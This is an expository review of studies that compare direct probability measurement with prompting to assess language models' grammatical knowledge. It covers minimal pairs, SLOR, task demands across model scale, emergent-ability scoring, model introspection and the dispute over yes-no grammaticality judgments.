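With this scoring, the yes-no question did better than direct measurement in five of the six models. Ide and colleagues conclude that Hu and Levy dismissed prompting after trying only basic forms of it. The criticism is partly fair, but Hu and Levy had said they did not reject prompting in general. The two studies also used different models, so the scoring may explain only part of the difference between their results.

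The table also goes against another of Hu and Levy's findings, since every model except the base version of Llama 3 did worse when it saw both sentences (five of the six). Ide and colleagues showed each pair in one random order and found that some models preferred a particular letter, which lowered their accuracy. Pasternak cancelled such preferences in both kinds of question, and his models generally did better when choosing between two sentences than when answering a yes-no question. Seeing both sentences therefore seems to help when the scoring treats the two formats alike, at least for his sentences, whose acceptability depends on the context.

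Ide and colleagues also improved direct measurement without asking the models a question. They put the statement "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" before each sentence and compared the probabilities of the resulting texts. This raised accuracy for all six models, including from 79.6% to 84.4% for the base version of Llama 3. The probability of a sentence on its own evidently does not reflect all the grammatical information in these models.

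### What a minimal pair controls

A probability comparison can also go wrong because one sentence describes something more common than the other. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* analyses this with a simple model of writing. A writer picks a message m with probability P(m), and then either expresses it correctly or makes an error. If the probability of an error is ε and there are K equally likely errors, then approximately

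P(correct sentence) = (1 − ε) × P(m)

P(sentence with one particular error) = (1 − ε) × (ε / K) × P(m).

Dividing the first probability by the second gives K/ε. The probability of the message cancels out, so the comparison works equally well for common and unusual topics. If the error probability ε is 1% and there are K = 50 possible errors, the correct sentence is 5,000 times as probable as the incorrect one.

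If the incorrect sentence suggests a different message, m′, the ratio becomes (K/ε) × P(m)/P(m′). The incorrect sentence then has the higher probability if m′ is more than K/ε times as probable as m. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". People write far more often about one moon than about several. Similarly, "He went to the store herself" could have a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself", since "he" starts far more sentences than "Cordelia".

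The paper tests the analysis on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. The log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, as expected if both depend on the same message. Pairs with larger differences in log probability also tended to have larger differences in people's ratings. In English, this relationship was weaker for less closely matched pairs, but the Chinese data showed no clear pattern of this kind.

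Probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences less well when they aren't compared in matched pairs. GPT-2 and Llama 3 chose correctly in about 80% of matched pairs. When all the sentences were pooled, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even with corrections for length or word frequency. Evelina Leivada and colleagues had objected in 2024 that people can judge a sentence without seeing its partner, so a method that needs pairs already reveals a difference between people and models. The paper's analysis explains why no single probability cut-off reliably separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but it does not show whether models can judge single sentences as people do.

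One common correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) gives it as

SLOR = [log P(S) − log Pᵤ(S)] / |S|,

where |S| is the length of the sentence and Pᵤ(S) is its probability based only on how frequent its words are. Suppose a five-word sentence has a log probability of −20, and its word frequencies alone would give −35. Its SLOR is 15/5, or 3. Replacing a common word with a rare one might lower the two figures to −28 and −43. The sentence is now about 3,000 times less probable (with natural logarithms), but its SLOR is still 3.

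Such corrections are less useful for comparing the two sentences in a pair. When Ide and colleagues divided each sentence's log probability by its number of tokens, accuracy on BLiMP fell by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. If an error causes a word to be split into more tokens, dividing by the larger number cancels part of the penalty for the error.

White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, tested how well sentence pairs control for word frequency. They rebuilt BLiMP's 67 sentence patterns with common, rare and very rare words, using 1,000 pairs per pattern at each frequency level. The sentences became much less probable as the words became rarer. But accuracy in the seven base models fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between common and very rare words.

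Some losses were much larger than the average, such as a 14-point drop in accuracy on one test of the passive. A typical pair from such tests is "Splicers weren't readjusted" and "Splicers weren't flounced", where the second is wrong because "flounce" doesn't take an object. The verbs differ, so their frequencies affect the comparison, and a model also has to know how "flounce" is used. People also found these items hard. For patterns on which the models had declined, three native speakers answered "cannot decide" for 16% of the pairs with common words and 33% of those with very rare ones. Some of the apparent loss of grammar may therefore come from unclear test items.

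### Where prompts do better in newer models

White and Arase also compared direct measurement with a yes-no question, which they scored across the pair, as Ide and colleagues had done. The results for Gemma 4, a model family Google released in 2026, differed between versions.

| Gemma 4 version | Direct measurement | Yes-no question |
|---|---|---|
| E4B, base | 77.3% | 52.9% |
| 31B, base | 77.4% | 81.1% |
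| 31B, instruction-tuned | 58.9% | 88.3% |

The last column shows that instruction tuning did not destroy much of the 31B model's knowledge of grammar, although direct measurement alone would suggest that it did. Direct measurement alone would also suggest that the smaller E4B model knows as much grammar as the 31B base model. White and Arase suggest that after instruction tuning, the probability of a bare sentence partly reflects what the model expects in a dialogue. The effect was unusually strong in Gemma. Instruction tuning lowered direct accuracy by 1.4 points in the largest Qwen2.5 model and raised it by 1.1 points in Llama 3.1 70B.

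Hu and Levy concluded that failing a metalinguistic prompt does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. The Gemma result supports the same caution about measuring word probabilities directly, because this can also add a task demand when the test sentence is unlike anything the model would normally write.

Pasternak's experiments with stressed words support this explanation. He marked stress with capitals, bold type and other common devices in 282 pairs of sentences, and tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Measuring probabilities directly beat chance in every model and beat prompting in the smaller ones. But the best result, 95.3%, came from prompting Gemma 4 31B to choose between two sentences. Pasternak reasoned that models rarely use bold type or capitals without a reason, so both sentences in a pair are improbable and the difference between their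 probabilities becomes less informative. In a forced choice, the model only has to read the marks.

He then replaced the usual marks with random strings of symbols, which models are even less likely to write. If he was right, this should harm direct measurement more than forced choice. Accuracy fell for both, but more for direct measurement. He tested each of the 17 models with two versions of the forced-choice prompt, which gave 34 combinations. Forced choice was significantly better than direct measurement in 5 of them with the usual marks, and it was better in 12 with the random symbols.

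In tests of factual knowledge, the two methods also differ because a prompt usually shows the possible answers. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested 95 models on almost 89,000 multiple-choice questions. For the direct test, a separate model turned each answer option into a statement, and the tested model passed if the correct statement had the highest probability per token. Small models often did better on the statements, while large ones did much better when they answered the question. In a control with 51 models, the researchers kept the question and all its options in the text and compared the probabilities of the options. These scores rose with model size much as the scores for written answers did. This suggests that the large models benefited from seeing the question with its options, and that measuring probabilities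 did not in itself lower their scores. Bondielli and colleagues also warn that the wording of the statements affects their probabilities.

Prompts did better in two other papers from 2026, but neither is a clean test of hidden knowledge. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) studies generics, general statements such as "Ducks lay eggs" that people accept even though only some ducks do. In six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the models' answers correlated with people's acceptance at 0.51 to 0.84. Two probability measures that didn't use a question, one of them SLOR, correlated at 0.29 to 0.46. But this analysis compares sentences about different things, so the direct measures have no matched sentence to cancel out the effect of the topic.

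*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests inferences such as the one from "some students passed" to "not all students passed". Prompting produced higher scores than direct probability measurement in nearly all models and settings, apart from a few small Flan-T5 models. The paper defines accuracy as the share of all items answered "true", so a model that tended to answer "true" could score well without drawing any inference. Adding items whose correct answer is "false" would distinguish drawing the inference from favouring "true".

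## Whether the gap shrinks in larger and longer-trained models

In the experiments above, prompts often failed in small models and worked in large ones. Hu and Frank predicted this pattern in 2024 by analogy with children. They reasoned that a weaker model may have an ability but lack the resources to handle a demanding test of it, while a stronger model can handle the test. If so, the demand gap should be widest in the weakest models. The alternative was that weak models would do equally badly however researchers tested them.

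Hu and Frank used a model's size and training length as rough measures of its general capability. They did not claim that a model with 7 billion parameters resembles a young child.

### Four tests of 13 base models

The 13 models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters and came from five families released in 2023 and early 2024: Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. Hu and Frank compared production with forced choice in two kinds of reasoning problem. One kind, the digit matrix, looks like this:

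[5 9 3] [8 9 2] [1 9 7]
[8 4 7] [1 4 3] [5 4 2]
[1 2 2] [5 2 7] [

The middle digit stays the same within a row, and every row uses the same three first digits and the same three last digits in a different order, so the missing entry is 8 2 3. In the production test, the model continued the text until it closed the bracket, and in the forced choice it picked from a fixed set of answers. The other reasoning problems were like the one about the chair and the coat, and their forced choice offered only the right answer and the tempting one.

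The remaining two tests compared a metalinguistic prompt with direct measurement. For word prediction, Hu and Frank used passages like the one about the breakfast, from LAMBADA, a collection in which the last word of each passage depends on the whole passage. If the log probability of that word is −1 without the question and −4 with it, the gap is 3, so the question made the word about 20 times less probable. For grammar, they used 650 minimal pairs from BLiMP and a second set of pairs, and in the prompt they asked the model which sentence in each pair was more grammatical.

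The gap tended to narrow with size in all four tests, but the statistical support varied:

| Ability | Higher-demand test | Lower-demand test | Effect of size on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices | Production | Forced choice | Significant (p = 0.009) |
| Problems with a tempting answer | Production | Forced choice | Not significant |
| Word prediction | Prompt | Direct measurement | Significant (p = 0.005) |
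| Grammar | Prompt | Direct measurement | Significant (p = 0.046) |

The grammar result is the weakest of the three significant ones, since it would not be significant after a standard correction for running four tests. The gap hardly changed with size in Pythia or OLMo, whose prompted answers stayed close to chance. Hu and Frank tested only one size of Mistral, so the evidence for a trend within families comes from Gemma and Llama 2. The larger Gemma model was also trained on three times as much text as the smaller one, so size may not be the only cause.

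Pythia was an exception in the reasoning tests too, where its gap stayed about the same at every size. Hu and Frank speculate that this is because the Pythia models were trained on roughly a tenth as much data as the others. If so, adding parameters may help a model handle task demands only when it has also been trained on enough text.

On problems with a tempting wrong answer, the gap between forced-choice and production scores was smaller in larger models, without any gain in ability. Small models slightly preferred the right price to the tempting one but gave much more probability to other answers, so they scored higher in the forced choice than in production. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting price, which narrowed the gap by lowering their forced-choice scores.

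Guessing can also create a gap that narrows with ability. Someone who knows nothing gets half the answers right when choosing between two prices and almost none when writing a price, while someone who knows everything gets them all right in both formats. So the gap must eventually close as knowledge increases, even if task demands affect all models equally. The grammar test avoids this problem because chance is 50% under both methods, and the word prediction test avoids it because it has no options to guess from. Word prediction is therefore the strongest evidence for Hu and Frank's claim.

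### Ten checkpoints of one model

Hu and Frank tested ten checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on digit matrices and word prediction. They left out the other two abilities because even the finished model did poorly on the more demanding tests of them.

On the digit matrices, accuracy rose faster early in training under forced choice than in production. In word prediction, the log probability of the last word soon levelled off at a high value when measured directly, but kept rising when measured by prompting. Training had a significant effect on the gap in both cases. A researcher who tested an early checkpoint only with prompts would have underestimated how well it predicted words.

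All ten checkpoints have the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain the change. But they come from a single training run, and Hu and Frank did not repeat the analysis with another model. Once scores from direct measurement had levelled off, any further improvement in prompted scores necessarily narrowed the gap.

### How the scale of measurement affects the gap

Hu and Frank measured the demand gap in log odds, except in word prediction. The odds are the proportion of correct answers divided by the proportion of incorrect ones, so an accuracy of 75% gives odds of 3. The gap is the natural log of the odds on the easier test minus the natural log of the odds on the harder test.

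Suppose a small model scores 75% on the easier test and 60% on the harder one. Its odds are 3 and 1.5, so the gap in log odds is ln 3 − ln 1.5 = 0.69. A larger model scores 99% and 95%, which gives odds of 99 and 19 and a gap of 1.65. The gap has shrunk from 15 to 4 percentage points but more than doubled in log odds, because the larger model makes five times as many errors on the harder test as on the easier one, while the small model makes only 1.6 times as many.

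The opposite can happen when scores are low, as the last two rows of the table show. All the accuracies are invented.

| Model | Easier test | Harder test | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, high scores | 75% | 60% | 15 | 0.69 |
| Large, high scores | 99% | 95% | 4 | 1.65 |
| Small, low scores | 10% | 2% | 8 | 1.69 |
| Large, low scores | 80% | 50% | 30 | 1.39 |

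Whether a gap shrinks can therefore depend on the scale used to measure it. Percentage points are useful for predicting how many questions a model will get wrong in one format but not in the other. Log odds are useful for comparing models at different levels of accuracy, because a four-point gain removes a larger share of the errors at 95% than at 60%.

For the grammar pairs, the choice of scale matters less. If both scores start at 50% or more and neither falls, a gap that shrinks in log odds also shrinks in percentage points. This reasoning does not apply to the digit matrices, where production scores can be much lower. A gap in log odds can also be infinite, for example if a model never writes a correct answer. Hu and Frank could not plot the smallest Pythia model for the problems with a tempting answer because its gap was infinite.

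### Sudden gains that come from the scoring

A similar problem affects claims that large models suddenly acquire abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near chance until models reach a certain size, then rises well above chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, then approximately

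probability that the whole answer is right = p^L

expected number of wrong tokens = L × (1 − p).

Suppose three models of increasing size get each token right with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, independently of the other tokens. They get a whole five-token answer right 3%, 17% and 59% of the time, which looks like a late jump, but the expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

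Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on arithmetic with GPT-3 models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Four-digit addition seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models when they scored whole answers, but the improvement was gradual when they counted the wrong characters or tokens in the same answers. They also generated more test problems, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of a hundred. With the larger test, even the smallest model performed above chance.

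More than 92% of the claims of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, relied on one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps in performance disappeared under a score that changes gradually with the probability of the correct option.

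Part of Hu and Frank's gap on the digit matrices may have the same cause. If a model has a 0.5 probability of getting each of the three digits right, it will write the whole answer correctly only 12.5% of the time. It can still pass the forced choice, as with the price of the coat. As the probability for each digit approaches 1, the gap closes even if the model has not become better at handling the test format. Hu and Frank count this as a task demand of production, but having to get every digit right is a different kind of demand from having to understand the question.

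Better scoring doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions during training. Their scores began to improve only once their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when the score was the probability of the correct choice. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks where performance jumped under scoring that gives partial credit, including French-to-English translation.

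Task demands could explain some of the remaining jumps. A model that cannot yet use a list of lettered options will give the correct letter no more probability than chance, whatever it knows about the subject. Even a gradual score would then jump when the model learns the format. Researchers could check this by also measuring the probability the model gives to the answer itself, without lettered options.

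### Models with 70 billion parameters or more

Hu and Frank predicted that the gap would approach zero, but Song and colleagues found in 2025 that it can reverse. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral families, using 670 pairs from BLiMP and 378 from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. Models below 70 billion parameters did better under direct measurement, and those with 70 billion or more did better when prompted.

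Song and colleagues used eight prompts. Five showed both sentences and asked for a choice between "1" and "2", and three asked about one sentence at a time. Their score combines both orders of each pair to cancel any preference for "1" or "2". With p₁ as the prompt that shows sentence S1 first and p₂ as the prompt that shows S2 first, the preference for S1 is

ΔMeta = ½ × {[log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁)] + [log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂)]}.

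For example, suppose a model's log probability for "1" is 3 higher than for "2" when S1 comes first, and 1 higher when S2 comes first. The first bracket is 3 and the second is −1, so the average is 1, which is how much the model prefers S1. The formula removes the model's bias of 2 towards answering "1".

The gap changed with model size mostly because prompted answers became more accurate. In Song and colleagues' regression, a tenfold increase in size multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.8 under prompting and about 1.07 under direct measurement. Instruction tuning may account for some of the difference, because the OLMo models were all small base models, while two of the large models were tested only in instruction-tuned versions.

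In Pasternak's 2026 experiments with stressed words, a forced-choice prompt beat direct measurement in the version of Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters, so a model doesn't need 70 billion parameters for prompting to work better. His results also suggest that the total number of parameters doesn't predict performance well for some designs. Two of his models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and both did worse than smaller ordinary models from the same families, especially when prompted.

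Increasing model size also does not help with every prompt. When Pasternak marked stress with random symbols, yes-no answers stayed around chance at every model size, while the larger models' forced-choice answers were well above chance. A poor prompt may explain this, but a trend found with one prompt still may not hold for another.

If prompts only made the task harder, prompted answers could match the direct ones but not beat them by a wide margin. The reversal therefore adds to the evidence from Gemma 4 that direct measurement also has task demands or misses some of what a model knows.

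### Similar accuracy with different errors

Although most of their models were accurate under both methods, Song and colleagues found that the two methods often disagreed about individual pairs. They measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Simple percentage agreement would be misleading here because two accurate methods agree on most pairs even if their errors are unrelated. If each method is right on 90% of pairs and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. They therefore agree on 82% of pairs, but kappa is 0.

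Song and colleagues found a kappa of around 0.25 across models and prompts. If two methods were each 90% accurate, that kappa would mean they agreed on 86.5% of pairs. Out of 1,000 pairs, each method would get 100 wrong, but only about 33 pairs would be wrong under both, compared with 10 if the errors were independent.

Random variation in either measurement would lower kappa, so a low kappa does not prove that the methods use different knowledge. For instance, the prompted answer may depend on an unimportant word in the question. Song and colleagues therefore also compared each model's answers with the probabilities from other models.

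### Whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities

If model A can report its own preferences, its prompted answers should match its own probabilities better than they match model B's. However, a better match could also arise because A and B have learned different things. Song and colleagues therefore compared nearly identical models, including some OLMo models that differed only in the order of their training data. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

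The first analysis covered the 294 grammar pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed with the rest, since pairs that every model gets right reveal little about any one of them. The correlation between prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. It was slightly higher between similar models than between dissimilar ones, but a model's prompted preferences correlated no more strongly with its own direct preferences than with those of its siblings.

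Judging grammar may be an unusually hard thing to report on, so the second experiment used word prediction. Each item had a beginning and two possible last words of similar frequency. There were four sets of 1,000 items:

- Wikipedia sentences, such as one in which Van Gogh declares his love and proposes "marriage" or "fielder"
- news sentences from late October 2024, after most of the models' training data had ended
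- nonsense sentences, made by replacing every word in the news sentences with another of the same part of speech
- random sequences of words

Good models tend to agree on the real sentences because these have a right answer, which leaves little room for a model to match itself better than it matches the others. The nonsense and random items have no right answer, so a model's preference for one ending is more likely to be specific to that model.

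The models almost always chose the original ending for the real sentences. On the nonsense and random items, their prompted answers favoured neither ending overall. No model's prompted answers matched its own probabilities better than the similarity between models would predict in any of the four sets. The next table gives average correlations for the OLMo models, calculated from Song and colleagues' regression results.

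| Test material | Match with another OLMo model | Match with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, pairs with disagreement | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | 0.363 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | 0.361 |
| News | 0.395 | 0.398 |
| Nonsense | 0.155 | 0.161 |
| Random words | 0.180 | 0.188 |

None of the differences is significant, but siblings are so alike that this test could miss a modest effect. Suppose a model's answers depended only on its own probabilities plus random noise, and correlated with them at 0.36. If its sibling's probabilities correlated with its own at 0.95, the answers would correlate with the sibling's at 0.36 × 0.95, or 0.34, and an advantage of 0.02 is hard to detect. The advantage could be larger when the models are less similar. But once Song and colleagues had controlled for similarity in the grammar test, models' answers matched the probabilities of models from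 other families slightly better than their own. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a null result can't rule out introspection in other settings, such as larger commercial models.

### Training a model to predict itself

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, had reached a more positive conclusion with models trained to predict their own answers in hypothetical situations. For example, a model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should say that the second character of its answer would be "u". It had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

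Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of material. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. After it, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

To test whether the models had only learned general facts about their behaviour, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same kind of examples. After training on the behaviour of Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time, while Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour correctly 36.6% of the time, compared with 49.4% when GPT-4o predicted itself. More examples did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

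Each model did better on itself, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. But Song and colleagues object that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and each may predict its own behaviour better because the other learned from different data. Training closely related models to predict each other would test this objection directly.

Another experiment by Binder and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They changed the trained GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. The changed model predicted its new behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7%. If it had only memorised facts about itself during the earlier training, it should have predicted its old behaviour more accurately than its new behaviour.

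Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out internally what it would answer and then reads off the second character. If so, this is the step that Hu and Frank call accessing the prediction, which suggests that training can make it easier. But the skill was narrow, and models could not predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time.

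Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that a model that worked out an answer internally would have information that an outsider lacks. They argue that the model would still not be monitoring its own states, since it would only be repeating its usual calculation. They also reexamined studies in which models seemed to recognise patterns in their own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input words did as well as the models, so the models may not have needed access to that activity.

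Song and colleagues tested models without special training, so their results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues, whose models also showed little ability to predict their own behavior before training. Song and colleagues' result is more relevant to ordinary prompts because most researchers who ask a model about grammar do not first train it to report its own probabilities.

Song and colleagues conclude that prompted answers draw on real knowledge of language, but not the same knowledge that a model uses to assign probabilities to sentences. Pasternak suggests that both methods measure linguistic competence. A model both interprets and produces text, and it may use different information for each. He compares prompting with comprehension in people and string probability with production. This would explain why a large model can do better when prompted, although random error and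 the demands of direct measurement could also explain it.

Whichever explanation is right, equal accuracy does not show that two methods draw on the same information. If both methods score 90% with a kappa of 0.25, a model is right under direct measurement on about two thirds of the sentence pairs it gets wrong when prompted. A linguist who used the prompted answers to list the constructions a model has not learned would get a largely different list from one who used its probabilities.

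## The dispute over yes-no grammaticality judgments

Two research groups have drawn opposite conclusions from the same 80 English sentences. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) asked three models whether each sentence was grammatically correct, and concluded from the answers that the models had not learned the rules of grammar. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) tested the sentences in other ways and concluded that models generalise about grammar much as people do.

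### Eighty sentences, ten times each

The sentences cover eight areas of grammar, with five correct and five incorrect in each. The areas include agreement, pronouns, the order of adverbs and centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. One incorrect sentence, shortened here, is "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen", which lacks a verb for "the athlete", such as "won".

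Two of the models, davinci2 and davinci3, were text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 models that Hu and Levy also tested. The third was ChatGPT as of February 2023. Each model answered the question "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence, or 800 times in all. For comparison, 80 native speakers answered the same question by pressing C for correct or N for not correct. Each person saw one of the eight areas and judged its ten sentences ten times each, in random order.

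Dentella and colleagues report each model's accuracy and how often it said yes. Half of the sentences were grammatical, so these two figures are enough to calculate the rest of the table. For example, the share of grammatical sentences that got a yes is the yes rate plus the accuracy minus 50%. The values of d′ and c are approximate because they pool all eight areas.

| Model | "Yes" overall | Accuracy | "Yes" to correct sentences | "Yes" to incorrect sentences | d′ | c |
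|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 60% | 59% | 69% | 51% | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| davinci3 | 89% | 56% | 95% | 84% | 0.6 | −1.3 |
| ChatGPT | 75% | 57% | 82% | 68% | 0.4 | −0.7 |

The yes bias varied widely between the models, but their sensitivity was always low. Without the bias, accuracy would rise only to about 59% for davinci2 and ChatGPT and 63% for davinci3. The bias explains why most of the errors were on incorrect sentences, but not why there were so many errors. People did about as well as the models on the correct sentences and much better on the incorrect ones.

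Dentella and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the bias, and call both speculative. The models may answer yes by default when the answer is unclear, or they may judge too many sentences grammatical because their training data contain far more grammatical than ungrammatical English.

### What unstable answers mean

The models also changed their answers when they received the same sentence again. Dentella and colleagues counted oscillations, which are answers that differ from the previous answer to the same sentence, and deviations, which are the times a model gave its less frequent answer to that sentence. Five yeses followed by five noes contain one oscillation and five deviations, while ten answers that alternate between yes and no contain nine oscillations and five deviations. The models averaged 1.84 deviations in ten answers.

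They regard this inconsistency as evidence that the model has no knowledge of the rules, since a speaker who has learned a rule applies it every time. Consistently wrong answers would at least have suggested that the model was following some strategy.

But the models ran on default settings, which make their word choice partly random. If a model always has an 80% probability of answering yes to a sentence, it will answer no about twice in ten tries, which is roughly the instability that Dentella and colleagues observed. A person who was 80% sure would probably say yes all ten times. The difference in stability may therefore come from how the software picks an answer, and researchers can remove it by always taking the model's most probable answer.

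Dentella and colleagues similarly kept only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence. The share of yes answers rose from 74.7% to 85.0%, and the models became more accurate on grammatical sentences and less accurate on ungrammatical ones. Removing random choice exposed more of the yes bias but did not make the models accurate.

Davinci2 did worse on incorrect sentences than the paper suggests, because its answers were close to coin tosses. It probably averaged between 2.8 and 3.8 deviations, and a fair coin tossed ten times lands on its less frequent side 3.8 times on average. Dentella and colleagues instead compare davinci2's average with the maximum of 5, and take the gap as a sign that the model still preferred one of the answers.

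People became more accurate and more consistent as the sentences were repeated, and the models did not. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because a person who sees the same ten sentences for the tenth time can remember earlier answers and has seen correct and incorrect examples of one construction close together. A model that receives each question separately has no record of the others. The statistical analysis found no significant difference in stability between people and models at the start of the session.

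### The same sentences in matched pairs

Hu and colleagues object that the question tests both the model's grammar and its understanding of the phrase "grammatically correct". *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* illustrates this with an imaginary model whose training data never contain the word "grammatical". Such a model would have learned as much about sentence structure as any other, but it could not answer the question.

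Dentella and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They argue that models display a warning when they cannot carry out a request, and no warnings appeared during the test. The lack of warnings is weak evidence that the models understood the question, because a model can misread a question and still answer it fluently.

Hu and colleagues avoided the yes-no question by writing a partner for each of the 80 sentences to form a minimal pair, then using direct measurement on davinci2 and davinci3. Both models scored at or near 100% in seven of the eight areas.

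Signal detection theory predicts that if the yes-no answers revealed everything the models could distinguish, their d′ values would correspond to 63% to 68% accuracy in a choice between two sentences. Comparing the models' probabilities gave higher accuracy, so the probabilities must have contained information about grammar that the answers did not.

The exception was centre embedding, on which people scored only 47.1% in the original yes-no test, slightly below chance. English readers often accept a centre-embedded sentence with a missing verb, apparently because they lose track of one of the subjects. The illusion does not occur in German or Dutch, where verbs come at the end of such clauses, so experience with a language seems to matter as well as memory. Results also depend on the material and the method. Wang's *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models* found that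 native speakers' acceptability judgments sharply separated grammatical from ungrammatical centre-embedded sentences. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 also gave the two versions different surprisals, but did not separate them as sharply.

Hu and colleagues also compared each sentence's surprisal with its partner's. The less surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, the more often people had accepted it. The correlation was −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3, so the differences in surprisal account for about half the variation in acceptance.

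Part of that correlation follows from the models' success on the pairs. Correct sentences have lower surprisal than their incorrect partners, and people accept most of the correct sentences and reject most of the incorrect ones. A measure that only separated correct from incorrect sentences would therefore also correlate with acceptance. Correlations within each group would be better evidence that surprisal reflects finer differences in people's judgments.

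### Repeating the question in the form that people saw

In the original experiment, people had to press one of two keys, but the models could reply in any words. Hu and colleagues therefore gave models the prompt that people had seen, including the instruction to respond with C or N. They tested davinci2, davinci3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

Changing the form of the answer removed the yes bias in every model except davinci2, although Dentella and colleagues had presented the bias as a general property of the models. The new prompt both restricted the replies and replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, so it is still unclear which change was responsible.

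Without its bias, davinci3 did not do much better. Both davinci models stayed near chance, as expected from their low sensitivity. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people when answers were graded by the original labels.

Dentella and colleagues were right that the two older models could not judge the sentences as people do, even with the same instructions. But the pair test shows that these judgments are a poor guide to the grammatical information in the models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, only the answers are available.

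### Whether one cut-off should work for every sentence

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, argue that Hu and colleagues changed the test instead of reanalysing it. People had judged one sentence at a time, while the models only had to favour one sentence over another. More than half of the sentences were also new. Leivada and colleagues think a sentence either breaks a rule or does not, and a speaker can tell without seeing an alternative.

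They reason that if surprisal carries information about grammaticality, some level of surprisal should separate correct sentences from incorrect ones. In the data from Hu and colleagues, the best possible cut-off classified 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, almost the same as the models' original yes-no scores of 59% and 56%. They also applied the method to the 13 base models that Hu and Frank had tested, both on these sentences and on BLiMP, and the best cut-offs classified 55–61% of sentences correctly.

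The close similarity between the scores is probably a coincidence. Leivada and colleagues used the total surprisal of each sentence, which grows with every word. One of the correct sentences, about an ancient manuscript in a library, has 26 words, while "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which is labelled incorrect, has six. At an average of 5 bits per word, the long sentence has a surprisal of 130 bits. Even at 10 bits per word, the short one has only 60. Any cut-off that accepts the manuscript sentence would then also accept the one about Gary.

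The model of writing described earlier makes it possible to estimate how badly a cut-off would do even if a model's grammar were perfect. Suppose every error makes a sentence 5,000 times less probable, which lowers its log probability by 8.5 in natural logarithms. Suppose also that differences in length and topic give the log probabilities of correct and incorrect sentences alike a bell-shaped spread of 15. The best cut-off lies midway between the two averages, and the proportion it classifies correctly is

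Φ(8.5 / (2 × 15)) = Φ(0.28), or about 61%.

The same model would be right every time on matched pairs, because length and topic cancel out. The spread of 15 is invented, but it is modest for a set that includes sentences of 6 and 26 words. An accuracy of 60% with a cut-off is therefore to be expected whether or not the model has learned the grammar.

Total reading time, a comparable measure in people, would almost certainly also fail to separate these sentences, because the long ones take longer to read. Nobody would conclude from that that the readers did not know English.

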